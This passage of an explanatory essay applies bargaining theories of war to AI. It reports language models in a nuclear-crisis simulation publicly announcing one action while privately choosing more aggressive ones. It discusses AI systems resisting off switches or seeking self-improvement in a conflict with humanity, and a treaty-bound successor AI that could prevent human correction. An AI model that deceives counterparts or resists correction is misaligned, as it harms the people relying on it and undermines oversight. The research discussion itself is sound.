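|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made a threat significantly more credible than a costless one in every case except installment costs. A low cost helped only when the sender could recover it. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. The rows are hard to compare because the ratings for costless threats range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the four scenarios must have affected the answers.

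The participants in that survey had nothing at stake. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which participants played senders and receivers. Senders randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were about equally likely to yield with or without the signal, contrary to what senders expected. Costless threats deterred 51 percent of receivers in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory version at MIT. The signal cost only 2 on the ten-point scale, a level that also failed to persuade people in the later survey. But in these games, only resolved senders should have paid even that much, so a receiver who followed the theory would have believed them.

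However, survey experiments by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that both sinking costs and tying hands made threats more credible, and that a sample of political elites responded much as the public did. People therefore seem able to recognize a costly signal when a survey describes it, but may not act on it when they have to decide whether to yield.

### Signals that AI agents could send

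An AI agent could tie its hands by placing a deposit with a neutral third party, which would keep the money if the agent made a threat and then backed down. In the worked example, the deposit would have to be at least 0.9. The agent could sink costs by giving up money or computing time for no benefit other than the signal. Either signal would be informative only if the agent, or the principal it acts for, cared about the loss, so an agent that spends computing time someone else pays for reveals little about its resolve.

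Reputation could also work differently for AI agents, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent in separate negotiations. If rivals know that the copies share a model and can see their past behavior, one copy backing down makes the others' threats less credible. A loss that would be trivial in one negotiation could then add up across the others to enough to deter bluffing. This works only if rivals can verify which model they face and the copies care about one another's results. It also fails if the developer can replace the model with one that behaves differently.

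These penalties carry the same risk as audience costs. An agent that would otherwise have conceded may fight to save its deposit, and if the penalty is automatic, nobody can waive it when the threat turns out to be a mistake.

### Words and actions in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared what language models announced with what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models publicly announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. A false announcement carried no penalty except its effect on the model's reputation.

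Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 percent of the time. The models also rated each rival's credibility by whether its recent actions had matched its announcements (consistency) and whether it followed through on its stated goals (resolve). The table shows how often each model received the highest and lowest ratings.

| Model rated | Consistency: highly credible | Consistency: not credible | Resolve: highly credible | Resolve: not credible |
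|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 8% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 9% | 51% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 21% | 26% | 20% |

Claude's good reputation was misleading. It accurately announced 84 percent of its low-level actions, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. This is the opposite of a bluff, since Claude concealed its willingness to escalate, much as Bethmann Hollweg hid the strength of German support for Austria in 1914. Its rivals could see the pattern in their records but did not adapt to it.

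A record of empty threats could mislead rivals too. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a serious escalation and then did much less. On the next turn it announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose it. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilization, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions. A random accident then turned the campaign into full nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one in this way, and only the affected model was told, so some apparent deception may have been accidental.

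Costlier actions did not work well as threats either. After 268 nuclear-level moves, from alerts to attacks, rivals de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. According to Payne, the few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and even a fully credible threat achieves little against a rival that won't concede.

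Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but the evidence is thin because each pairing played only one game and the results were mixed. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's credibility highly, first used nuclear weapons on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, yet their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility but used nuclear weapons on turn 1.

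### Signaling restraint

A state may also need to convince a rival that it is not a threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) inverts Fearon's game to study this problem. It considers a future in which the United States seems likely to develop AI that would let it dominate other countries, and a rival might attack first to prevent this. Whether the rival fears such dominance matters more than whether it is technically possible.

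In their game, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 0.3 from a war, and B would lose 1 if A exploited its advantage. An aggressive A would gain 0.5 from exploiting it, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

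Sunk costs can't reassure B. If A is restrained, it would sink up to 0.3 to avoid a war. If A is aggressive, it would sink up to 0.8, because avoiding the war saves it 0.3 and also preserves its chance to gain 0.5. An aggressive A can therefore match any cost a restrained A would sink. The insincere sender gains more from this signal than the sincere one does, whereas the reverse is true when a state signals resolve.

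Tying hands can work if A would suffer a penalty of at least 0.5 for exploiting its advantage. An aggressive A would then gain nothing by exploiting it, so B would have no reason to attack. Both types accept the penalty, so B doesn't learn which type it faces, but it doesn't need to. The signal reveals A's type only in the special case where an aggressive A would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use.

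A large enough penalty is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and a dominant state might have little to fear from foreign audiences. A sum that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The country's intentions could also change once it had the power to act on them, or when new leaders took office.

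They therefore consider more speculative penalties that do not rely on public opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Or an automatic system could cut power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike. But a state with overwhelming power might retake the chips by force, and an adversary might trick the system into shutting down the data centers.

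Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the rival is uncertain, because partial reassurance may then be enough. In one example, B, the rival, attacks only if it thinks the chance that A will exploit it is above 30 percent. If B sees a 50 percent chance that A will gain the advantage and an 80 percent chance that A would then exploit it, the overall risk is 40 percent, and B attacks. Measures that reduced the 80 percent to 50 percent would lower the overall risk to 25 percent, and B would not attack.

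## Overconfidence and disagreement about who would win

In most of the signaling models, the odds of victory are known and the problem is how a party can show its resolve. But the two sides may disagree about the odds. If both are confident of winning, which political scientists call *mutual optimism*, there may be no settlement that both would accept.

### When optimism closes the bargaining range

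Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of its own. A's reservation value is then pA − cA and B's is pB − cB, which leaves A with at most 1 − pB + cB. The width of the range between these limits is

(cA + cB) − (pA + pB − 1)

The first bracket is the total cost of fighting. The second is the excess optimism, the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than one. Excess optimism shrinks the range of acceptable settlements by an equal amount, and no acceptable settlement remains once it exceeds the total cost of fighting.

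Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1. If both put their chances of winning at 55 percent, the range of divisions both would accept runs from 0.45 to 0.55, half its usual width. At 60 percent each, only an even split is left. At 70 percent each, both insist on at least 0.6, so no division satisfies them. The range can also disappear when only one side considers itself the favorite. Estimates of 90 and 35 percent, for example, add up to 125 percent, which is over the 120 percent limit for a deal.

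In an extreme version of Fearon's $100 example, both people are certain of winning. Each expects to gain $80 from fighting, so together they want $160, which is more than there is to divide. Much milder optimism is enough to rule out a deal when the stake is large compared with the costs. If the prize is $1,000 and fighting still costs $20 each, the bargaining range disappears when both sides put their chances of winning at 53 percent.

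In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and that nations that agree about it are very unlikely to fight. Fearon rejects the second claim, since A risks a war in the take-it-or-leave-it game even though both sides know the odds. Blainey attributed nations' optimism about winning to nationalist fervor, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon points out that these are all forms of irrationality, although other scholars had read the theory as a rationalist one.

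### Whether rational parties can disagree

The economist John Harsanyi argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should assign it the same probability. His argument assumes a *common prior*, meaning that the agents held the same beliefs before either learned anything privately. Under this assumption, rational agents can disagree only if they have different private information. Military analysts who read the same reports may still reach different conclusions because wars are too complicated for them to reason through fully. Fearon calls this a plausible explanation of disagreement, but it relies on *bounded rationality* instead of full rationality.

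In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that if rational parties have a common prior and their estimates are *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must match. Suppose A and B each learn that the other puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each should wonder what the other has seen that makes it so confident, and both should keep revising their estimates until their chances of winning add up to 100 percent.

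Private information can therefore explain why the two sides' estimates differ, but not why they fail to pool what they know. Fearon explains that failure by an incentive to mislead or keep secrets, such as Japan had in 1904. Research on lawsuits developed in a similar way. Early studies explained costly trials by the two sides' differing expectations of the verdict, and later studies traced those differences to private information about the strength of each side's case.

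### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational parties. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide at the same time whether to play. If both agree, each pays a small fee. The player with the higher number then wins 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie is worth nothing. If either declines, both get zero.

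A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, because each of these beats an average roll. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, she can then at best tie, so she should decline. Once both of them decline with a 4, the same argument rules out a 5. They would then play only if both had a 6, but they would tie and lose the fee, so they never play.

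Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for a broad class of conflicts. War requires both sides to stand firm, and either side can choose a settlement instead. The terms of that settlement may depend on the facts, including private ones, but not on which side asked for it. When war comes, both sides know that it is coming. Now take all the situations in which war would occur. Averaged over these, each side must expect its chance of winning to be at least as large as its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. Adding the two sides together gives

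1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB

because the chances of winning add up to one and so do the shares. This is impossible if fighting costs anything, so there is no equilibrium with war.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accept the mathematics but reject the premise that either side can choose peace alone. They give an example with no private information. Two states have even odds of winning, and fighting costs each 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The only settlement available gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game the first can prevent war by choosing the settlement. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the assumption prevents war here, whatever the parties believe. A state can't turn down an invasion the way a trader can turn down a bad bet, so to avoid one it has to offer its opponent at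 least what the opponent expects from fighting.

Fey and Ramsay chose their premise deliberately, because they argue that if one side wants to settle and can't, something other than *mutual* optimism has caused the war. They say the same about the take-it-or-leave-it game, where B's refusal ends A's optimism but A can't make a better offer under the rules. If the capitals had a hotline, at least one side would call with a proposal the other would accept.

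Slantchev and Tarar reply that A may still be too optimistic to make that offer. In their example, B's chance of winning is 75, 50 or 25 percent, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Suppose A thinks the probabilities of these three types are 30, 33 and 37 percent. A's best opening offer is one that only the weakest type accepts. If B refuses, A's estimate of its own chance of winning falls from about 52 to 38 percent. Yet if A could make one more offer, it would gamble again, on terms the strongest type would refuse. They also show that if the hotline is unlimited and war can start only when A stops making offers, A never has to concede anything, and a dissatisfied B is stuck with terms it likes less than war.

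Slantchev and Tarar's premise fits better where either side can attack or walk out, as in most crises and negotiations. But a side can be optimistic by their definition even when a bargaining range remains. In a simpler version of their model, B's chance of winning is either 75 or 25 percent, and A counts as optimistic if it thinks B is likely enough to be weak to justify a low offer. If war costs each side 0.1, A makes the low offer even when it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 40 percent, and a strong B puts its own at 75 percent. These chances add up to 1.15, and the excess of 0.15 is less than the total cost of 0.2, so both sides still prefer some settlements to war. They fight because A gambles on B being weak, which is the risk-reward trade-off again.

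Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. Whether optimism "causes" these wars depends partly on how "cause" is defined. Either way, a disagreement about strength leads rational parties to war only when something also keeps them from resolving the disagreement.

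### Telling the sources of optimism apart

When two sides both overestimate their chances of winning, the cause could be private information, bias or limited reasoning. One way to distinguish these causes is to see whether a side lowers its estimate when the other stands firm.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong, with a 75 percent chance of beating A, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. A therefore puts its own chance of winning at 50 percent. If only a strong B would refuse A's demand, a refusal should lower A's estimate to 25 percent. If half of weak opponents would also refuse, as a bluff, the estimate should fall only to 42 percent. If all of them would refuse, it should stay at 50 percent. Slantchev and Tarar argue more generally that standing firm is less informative in a crisis than in a trade, because a weak party gains by looking strong.

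A biased party keeps overestimating its chance of winning despite good evidence against this. A party with limited reasoning may miss what a refusal implies but change its mind once someone explains it. Neither flaw necessarily leads to war in Fey and Ramsay's game. Their result still holds if the parties sometimes ignore bad news or fail to learn from silence. It may not hold if a party rules out the true situation, or if the two sides start from different priors.

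Fearon argues that if private information about strength were often important, leaders should sometimes have concluded from a rival's refusal to back down that they were less likely to win. He knew of no clear case in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their views of a rival's resolve. He therefore suggests that bounded rationality may matter more than private information in disagreements about power. This is one scholar's reading of the record up to 1995, and leaders who thought a rival was resolved or bluffing would have had no reason to revise their estimates of its strength.

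Private information can make both sides too optimistic about winning one dispute, but if their estimates are well calibrated, it must make them too pessimistic in others. Across all disputes of a given kind, including those that settle, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning will then average 50 percent. A higher average suggests bias or poor reasoning.

### Overconfidence in a wargame

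Dominic Johnson and colleagues ran an experiment on overconfidence and war in 2006. According to a New Scientist report excerpted by Daily Kos, they recruited 200 volunteers to play the leaders of fictional countries in a computer game. The players estimated how they would rank among the 200. Those who went to war had ranked themselves 60th on average, and those who avoided war 75th. Accurate rankings would average about 100, so both groups were overconfident, especially the players who went to war.

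Players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels in saliva did not predict how well players expected to do.

These results fit the idea that overconfidence encourages war, but they don't establish it. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so a competitive temperament could have produced both the high predicted rankings and the attacks. Volunteers also predicted their rank among 200 players rather than their chance of beating a particular opponent, so their predictions cannot show whether optimism had closed the bargaining range. And they had far less to lose in a game than a leader has in a war.

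The later *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson and colleagues, 2011) proposes overconfidence as one solution to the puzzle of war, because overconfident actors underestimate the losses from fighting and overestimate the gains. The paper also uses a simulation of many competing agents to argue that overconfidence can bring advantages in war. If so, competition could preserve the bias even though the bias leads to avoidable fights.

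### Language models that expect to win

There is little direct evidence on whether language-model agents overestimate their chances of winning, and the clearest comes from debates instead of negotiations or wargames. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and after writing each speech, a model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. In some debates, models faced copies of themselves. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions.

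| Condition | Average estimate, first round | Average estimate, last round | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

By the last round between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 167 percent on average. If they had bargained over a prize with these beliefs, their combined expected losses from fighting would have had to reach about two-thirds of the prize's value before both would accept any settlement.

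Private information can't explain this. When each side gave its estimate, it had seen every speech except the other's latest, and calibrated estimates would still have averaged 50 percent. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65 percent, but their estimates varied much more from person to person.

Instructions reduced some of the overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why each side might win, the average estimate rose by only 3 points during the debate, though it still started at 67 percent. Models told that they had an even chance of winning gave an average opening estimate of 50 percent, but they may simply have repeated the number.

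The debates did not test whether a model lowers its estimate of its chance of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. The debaters could not concede, so an opponent that kept arguing revealed its strength only through the quality of its arguments. They could not settle either, so the experiment does not show that overconfidence makes models fight instead of settling. The researchers also had no reliable record of who won, because their AI judges often disagreed. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now much less capable than the best available.

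*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports some related evidence from debates between two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions about cause and effect. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against the other's objections. But the researchers had told both models to be confident, and the models were judging whether an answer was correct, not whether they would win.

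## Agreements that cannot be enforced

Two parties can agree about their strength, know each other's costs exactly, and see a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet still fight because they cannot count on each other to keep it. Fearon illustrates this *commitment problem* with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Both would gain from a promise to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce it, each is tempted to break it. The prospect of future dealings often keeps trading partners honest, but it does not help here because the victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate.

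### The advantage of striking first

In the basic bargaining model, A's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the fight. Suppose instead that A wins with probability pf if it attacks first, and with a lower probability ps if B does. A settlement that gives A a share x will last only if neither side would do better by attacking. For A, this means

x ≥ pf − cA

B's chance of winning if it attacks first is 1 − ps, so B keeps the peace only if

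1 − x ≥ 1 − ps − cB, or equivalently x ≤ ps + cB

No value of x meets both conditions if pf − cA is greater than ps + cB, which is the same as

pf − ps > cA + cB

Peace fails when the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined cost of fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 1, A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.4, so no division satisfies both. The advantage of striking first is 0.4, twice the combined cost. Both sides would prefer an even split to attacking at once with even odds, which would leave each expecting 0.4. But an even split doesn't prevent war, because either side can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack.

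A smaller advantage narrows the range of lasting settlements without eliminating it. If pf is 0.55 and ps is 0.45, A's share can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, which is half the usual range.

Other military advantages of attacking do not create this problem. If attackers only suffer smaller losses than defenders, a division that matches each side's chance of winning still gives neither side a reason to attack, because even the attacker suffers some losses. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive.

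Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every settlement. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same military technology until then. First-strike advantages became a concern only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed them against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. He thinks these advantages more plausibly narrowed the range of settlements both sides would accept, so that fewer costly signals were enough to commit them to war.

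### Fear of the later peace

Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon extends the bargaining model over time to explain how such a war could be rational.

A and B now divide a stake of size 1 in every period, indefinitely. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the entire stake from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period, then rises to p2 and stays there.

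Once A is stronger, it demands the most that B will accept without fighting:

x2 = p2 + cB × (1 − δ)

B can foresee this in the first period. The best A can do to placate B is to give up the whole stake for that one period, because any promise to take less than x2 later would not be credible. B attacks immediately if war is worth more than this offer:

(1 − p1) ÷ (1 − δ) − cB > 1 + δ × (1 − x2) ÷ (1 − δ)

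Substituting for x2 and rearranging gives Fearon's condition:

δ × p2 − p1 > cB × (1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.3 and cB = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02, so peace fails once p2 exceeds 0.32 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.356. A rise of less than six percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to cause war, even though B's loss from the war would equal a fifth of the value of the whole stream.

Suppose p2 is 0.5. War in the first period is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. If B waits, A will later demand 0.7, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 to B. B therefore attacks, even though both sides would prefer a permanent split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The split would be worth 4 to A and 6 to B, while war is worth less than 3 to A and 5 to B. But A would abandon the split as soon as it could demand 0.7.

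B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack. In the model, A never needs to attack, because B would give in. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great leverage over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States. The problem arises even when B knows that A wants to avoid war, because B also knows that A will use whatever bargaining power it has.

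B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fight rather than accept harsher terms later, A's growing strength would not improve A's bargaining position, and B would have no reason to attack now.

In 1914, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not claim that this logic produced the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

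A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

### Stakes that are a source of power

Sometimes a concession changes the balance of power. A state that gives up a mountain pass or an oil field may then be too weak to resist the next demand. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have contributed to the war, and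 he notes that private information also hampered the negotiations.

On this account, Finland refused even a small concession because of what would happen after it, though the refusal might have made the dispute look like one over something that could not be divided.

Concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. In later work that Powell (2006) describes, Fearon showed that two fully informed states never fight over territory if small transfers cause only small changes in their chances of winning. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. War becomes possible when a transfer causes a jump in military strength. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can cause war if the parties are patient enough. Powell shows that this happens because the fixed cost of war becomes negligible beside a stake that lasts indefinitely. If war instead destroys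 20 percent of the stake, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee war. The Finnish islands are a doubtful example by that standard, unless they mattered far more than their size suggests.

### Powell's common cause

Powell argues that first-strike advantages, preventive motives and strategic territory all cause war through large, rapid shifts in power. A state that doesn't attack gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, getting that chance raises A's probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 in a single step. Giving up strategic territory shifts power similarly. Powell also treats a lottery over an indivisible prize as a commitment problem, for the same reason that the coin toss between risk-seeking parties is one.

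His general condition compares the size of the shift with what the parties would save by keeping the peace. Let MA and MB be what each side can secure by fighting, and V the total value to be divided. Every equilibrium involves a costly fight if

δ × MA(next period) − MA(now) > V − [MA(now) + MB(now)]

In the preventive-war example, suppose war also costs A 2. Fighting now is then worth 1 to A and 5 to B, out of a total of 10, so peace saves 4. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, fighting next period will be worth 6 to A. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so B attacks. A cannot credibly promise B more than 4 of the 10 left to divide from the next period on, because A could get 6 by fighting.

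This shift is much larger than the one that caused war in Fearon's model, because Fearon lets A set the terms after it becomes stronger, so A takes everything B would save by avoiding war. Powell's condition concerns whether any way of bargaining could keep the peace. The table shows how much the answer depends on who gets the savings, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Who gets the savings from peace after the shift | A's later share if p2 is 0.5 | B attacks if p2 is above |
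|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.356 |
| Both, equally | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.756 |

An institution that protects the weaker side's share could therefore prevent some preventive wars without stopping the shift in power.

Powell also describes a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. If two very patient states must spend 25 percent of their combined resources on arms to keep the peace, and war would destroy only 20 percent, at least one of them will prefer to attack. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

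### Preventive war over advanced AI

Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke preventive war are "exceedingly rare" between states. Advanced AI might cause such a shift if the first country to develop it gained lasting dominance, which is what the rival fears in Patell and Guest's signaling game. An attack to stop this would usually be preventive in Fearon's terms, because the attacker would fear its rival's later dominance more than an imminent strike, though people often call such an attack "preemptive."

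In the model, total dominance means that p2 is 1 and B gets nothing after the first period. Peace is then worth at most 1 to B, the stake for a single period. With p1 at 0.3, B attacks if war would cost it less than 6, out of a total stake of 10. A conventional war might well cost less than 6, but a nuclear war could cost more than the entire stake, which would deter B even if it were certain that its rival would dominate it.

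This is one reason estimates of the danger differ. Another is that B may doubt dominance is possible at all, because the leading country would also have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, than to stop a rival from gaining one. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that a state with a monopoly can attack from a position of strength, so war is worth more to it than to a state that has fallen behind.

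### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between such systems and humanity.

On information, Goldstein points out that AI abilities are hard to measure, and that nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Neither side would have earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides might also analyze the same evidence differently, and people who see AI as just a tool might assume they could not lose.

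The main commitment problem he identifies is the growth of AI capabilities. More data and computing power make models better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build more capable successors. Humanity would therefore expect any bargain to become less favorable over time. The two most obvious subjects for a bargain would also affect the balance of power directly, because accepting an off switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

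Goldstein's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. He gives reasons to expect AI goals to conflict with ours, but he also defines the systems he studies as having conflicting goals. His argument therefore concerns the chance of war if alignment fails, and offers little evidence about how likely that failure is. He also sets aside systems far more powerful than people, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting and the bargaining model would no longer apply. But the faster capabilities grow, the less time AI spends at roughly human-level power. People would have the strongest reason to act before that stage, when shutting a system down might take little effort and would hardly count as a war.

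The information argument shows that both sides would be uncertain, but not that they would disagree. Goldstein anticipates this objection, so he adds differences in reasoning and human overconfidence. These could cause a war, but they are closer to bounded rationality than to Fearon's mechanisms.

The argument about power shifts is stronger, though not every increase in capability would cause war. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power somewhat. But Fearon's result on territory suggests that bargaining can handle shifts that are small and gradual, and Goldstein cites it to explain why sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous. A jump can provoke an attack in advance only if someone knows it might happen. An off switch is harder to phase in, since it either works or it doesn't.

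Goldstein also treats the lack of shared limits on fighting as a commitment problem, but his example describes a coordination problem. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, while AI systems may have no cities or civilians to spare. In the example, each side does best by fighting a limited war as long as the other does too, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to limit the war. The problem is also more relevant to how far a war would escalate than to why it would start.

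Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and property rights that would let AI systems trade with people and so lose more from a war. Limiting growth addresses the power shift most directly, but where several developers compete, a limit is an agreement that somebody has to enforce.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simpler game, in which people choose whether to trust an AGI or act against it first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, conflict is the only equilibrium. But the game does not explain why no bargain is available, because its payoffs are fixed and people cannot offer the AGI better terms for cooperating.

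### What could enforce a deal between AI agents

When AI agents trade on behalf of companies, courts can enforce many of their deals under ordinary contract law by holding the companies responsible. Commitment problems matter more where no court has power over the parties, or where an agent could gain more by breaking a deal than it would lose from the penalty. Experimenters can create or remove commitment problems by choosing whether to enforce the agents' agreements.

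Agents might also be able to enforce agreements themselves by inspecting each other's code. In the first-strike example, each agent could run a program that keeps the peace only if the other's program does the same. An agent that rewrote its program to attack would lose the advantage of surprise, because the other would see the change and respond. Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues on such conditional commitments. Fully informed agents that can make them and randomize together can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone.

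Agents can rely on the code they show each other only if it is the code they run and nobody can replace it later. A copy that passes inspection proves little if another version is running elsewhere. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty for a country that promises to build only AI that would refuse to help it dominate others. Its rivals would have to verify that every system they knew about behaved this way, and that the country had no secret ones. Even then, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could often remove, at little cost, its tendency to refuse.

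A deposit in escrow, like the one that could back up a threat, makes it unnecessary to inspect an agent's reasoning. In the first-strike example, a surprise attack gains only 0.1 over an even split, so a deposit of slightly more than 0.1 from each side would deter one. Preventing the preventive war takes a much larger deposit. If A agreed to a permanent share of 0.4 but could later demand 0.7, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.3 in every period, or 3 in total. A's deposit would have to exceed 3, and A could never get it back because, as Patell and Guest point out, a party whose deposit has a return date can wait until then to break its promise. A temporary deposit could still give the weaker side time to catch up.

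Another way to reduce first-strike advantages is to build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest discuss these "active shields," an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. The shields would not have to work perfectly. If they reduced A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.7 to 0.45, settlements that gave A between 0.35 and 0.4 would become stable. But A would get less than half, because B would still have its first-strike advantage. Both sides would do better to adopt the shields together.

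Clifton describes a more ambitious possibility, in which two AGIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both handed over their power to it, neither could exploit a later advantage. Any successors it built would also have to carry out the treaty. Patell and Guest note that guaranteeing this would be harder than making a single system reliable. Such a lasting guarantee could also prevent people from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

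These possibilities are the reason to think advanced AI agents could keep promises better than people or states can. Clifton doubts they would be available early on. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor, in which case they would be little better than people at solving commitment problems. If capabilities were growing quickly, even a short pause to build more transparent successors could cause the kind of power shift the agreement was meant to make safe.

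A partial improvement in agents' ability to commit would not necessarily reduce conflict. An agent that can commit to keeping a promise can usually also commit to carrying out a threat. Clifton warns that agents might make threats more often if those threats were more credible, and that the losses from failed threats could outweigh the gains from better agreements. Two agents might also commit to incompatible demands before either learned of the other's commitment.

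## Experiments on commitment problems with people and AI agents

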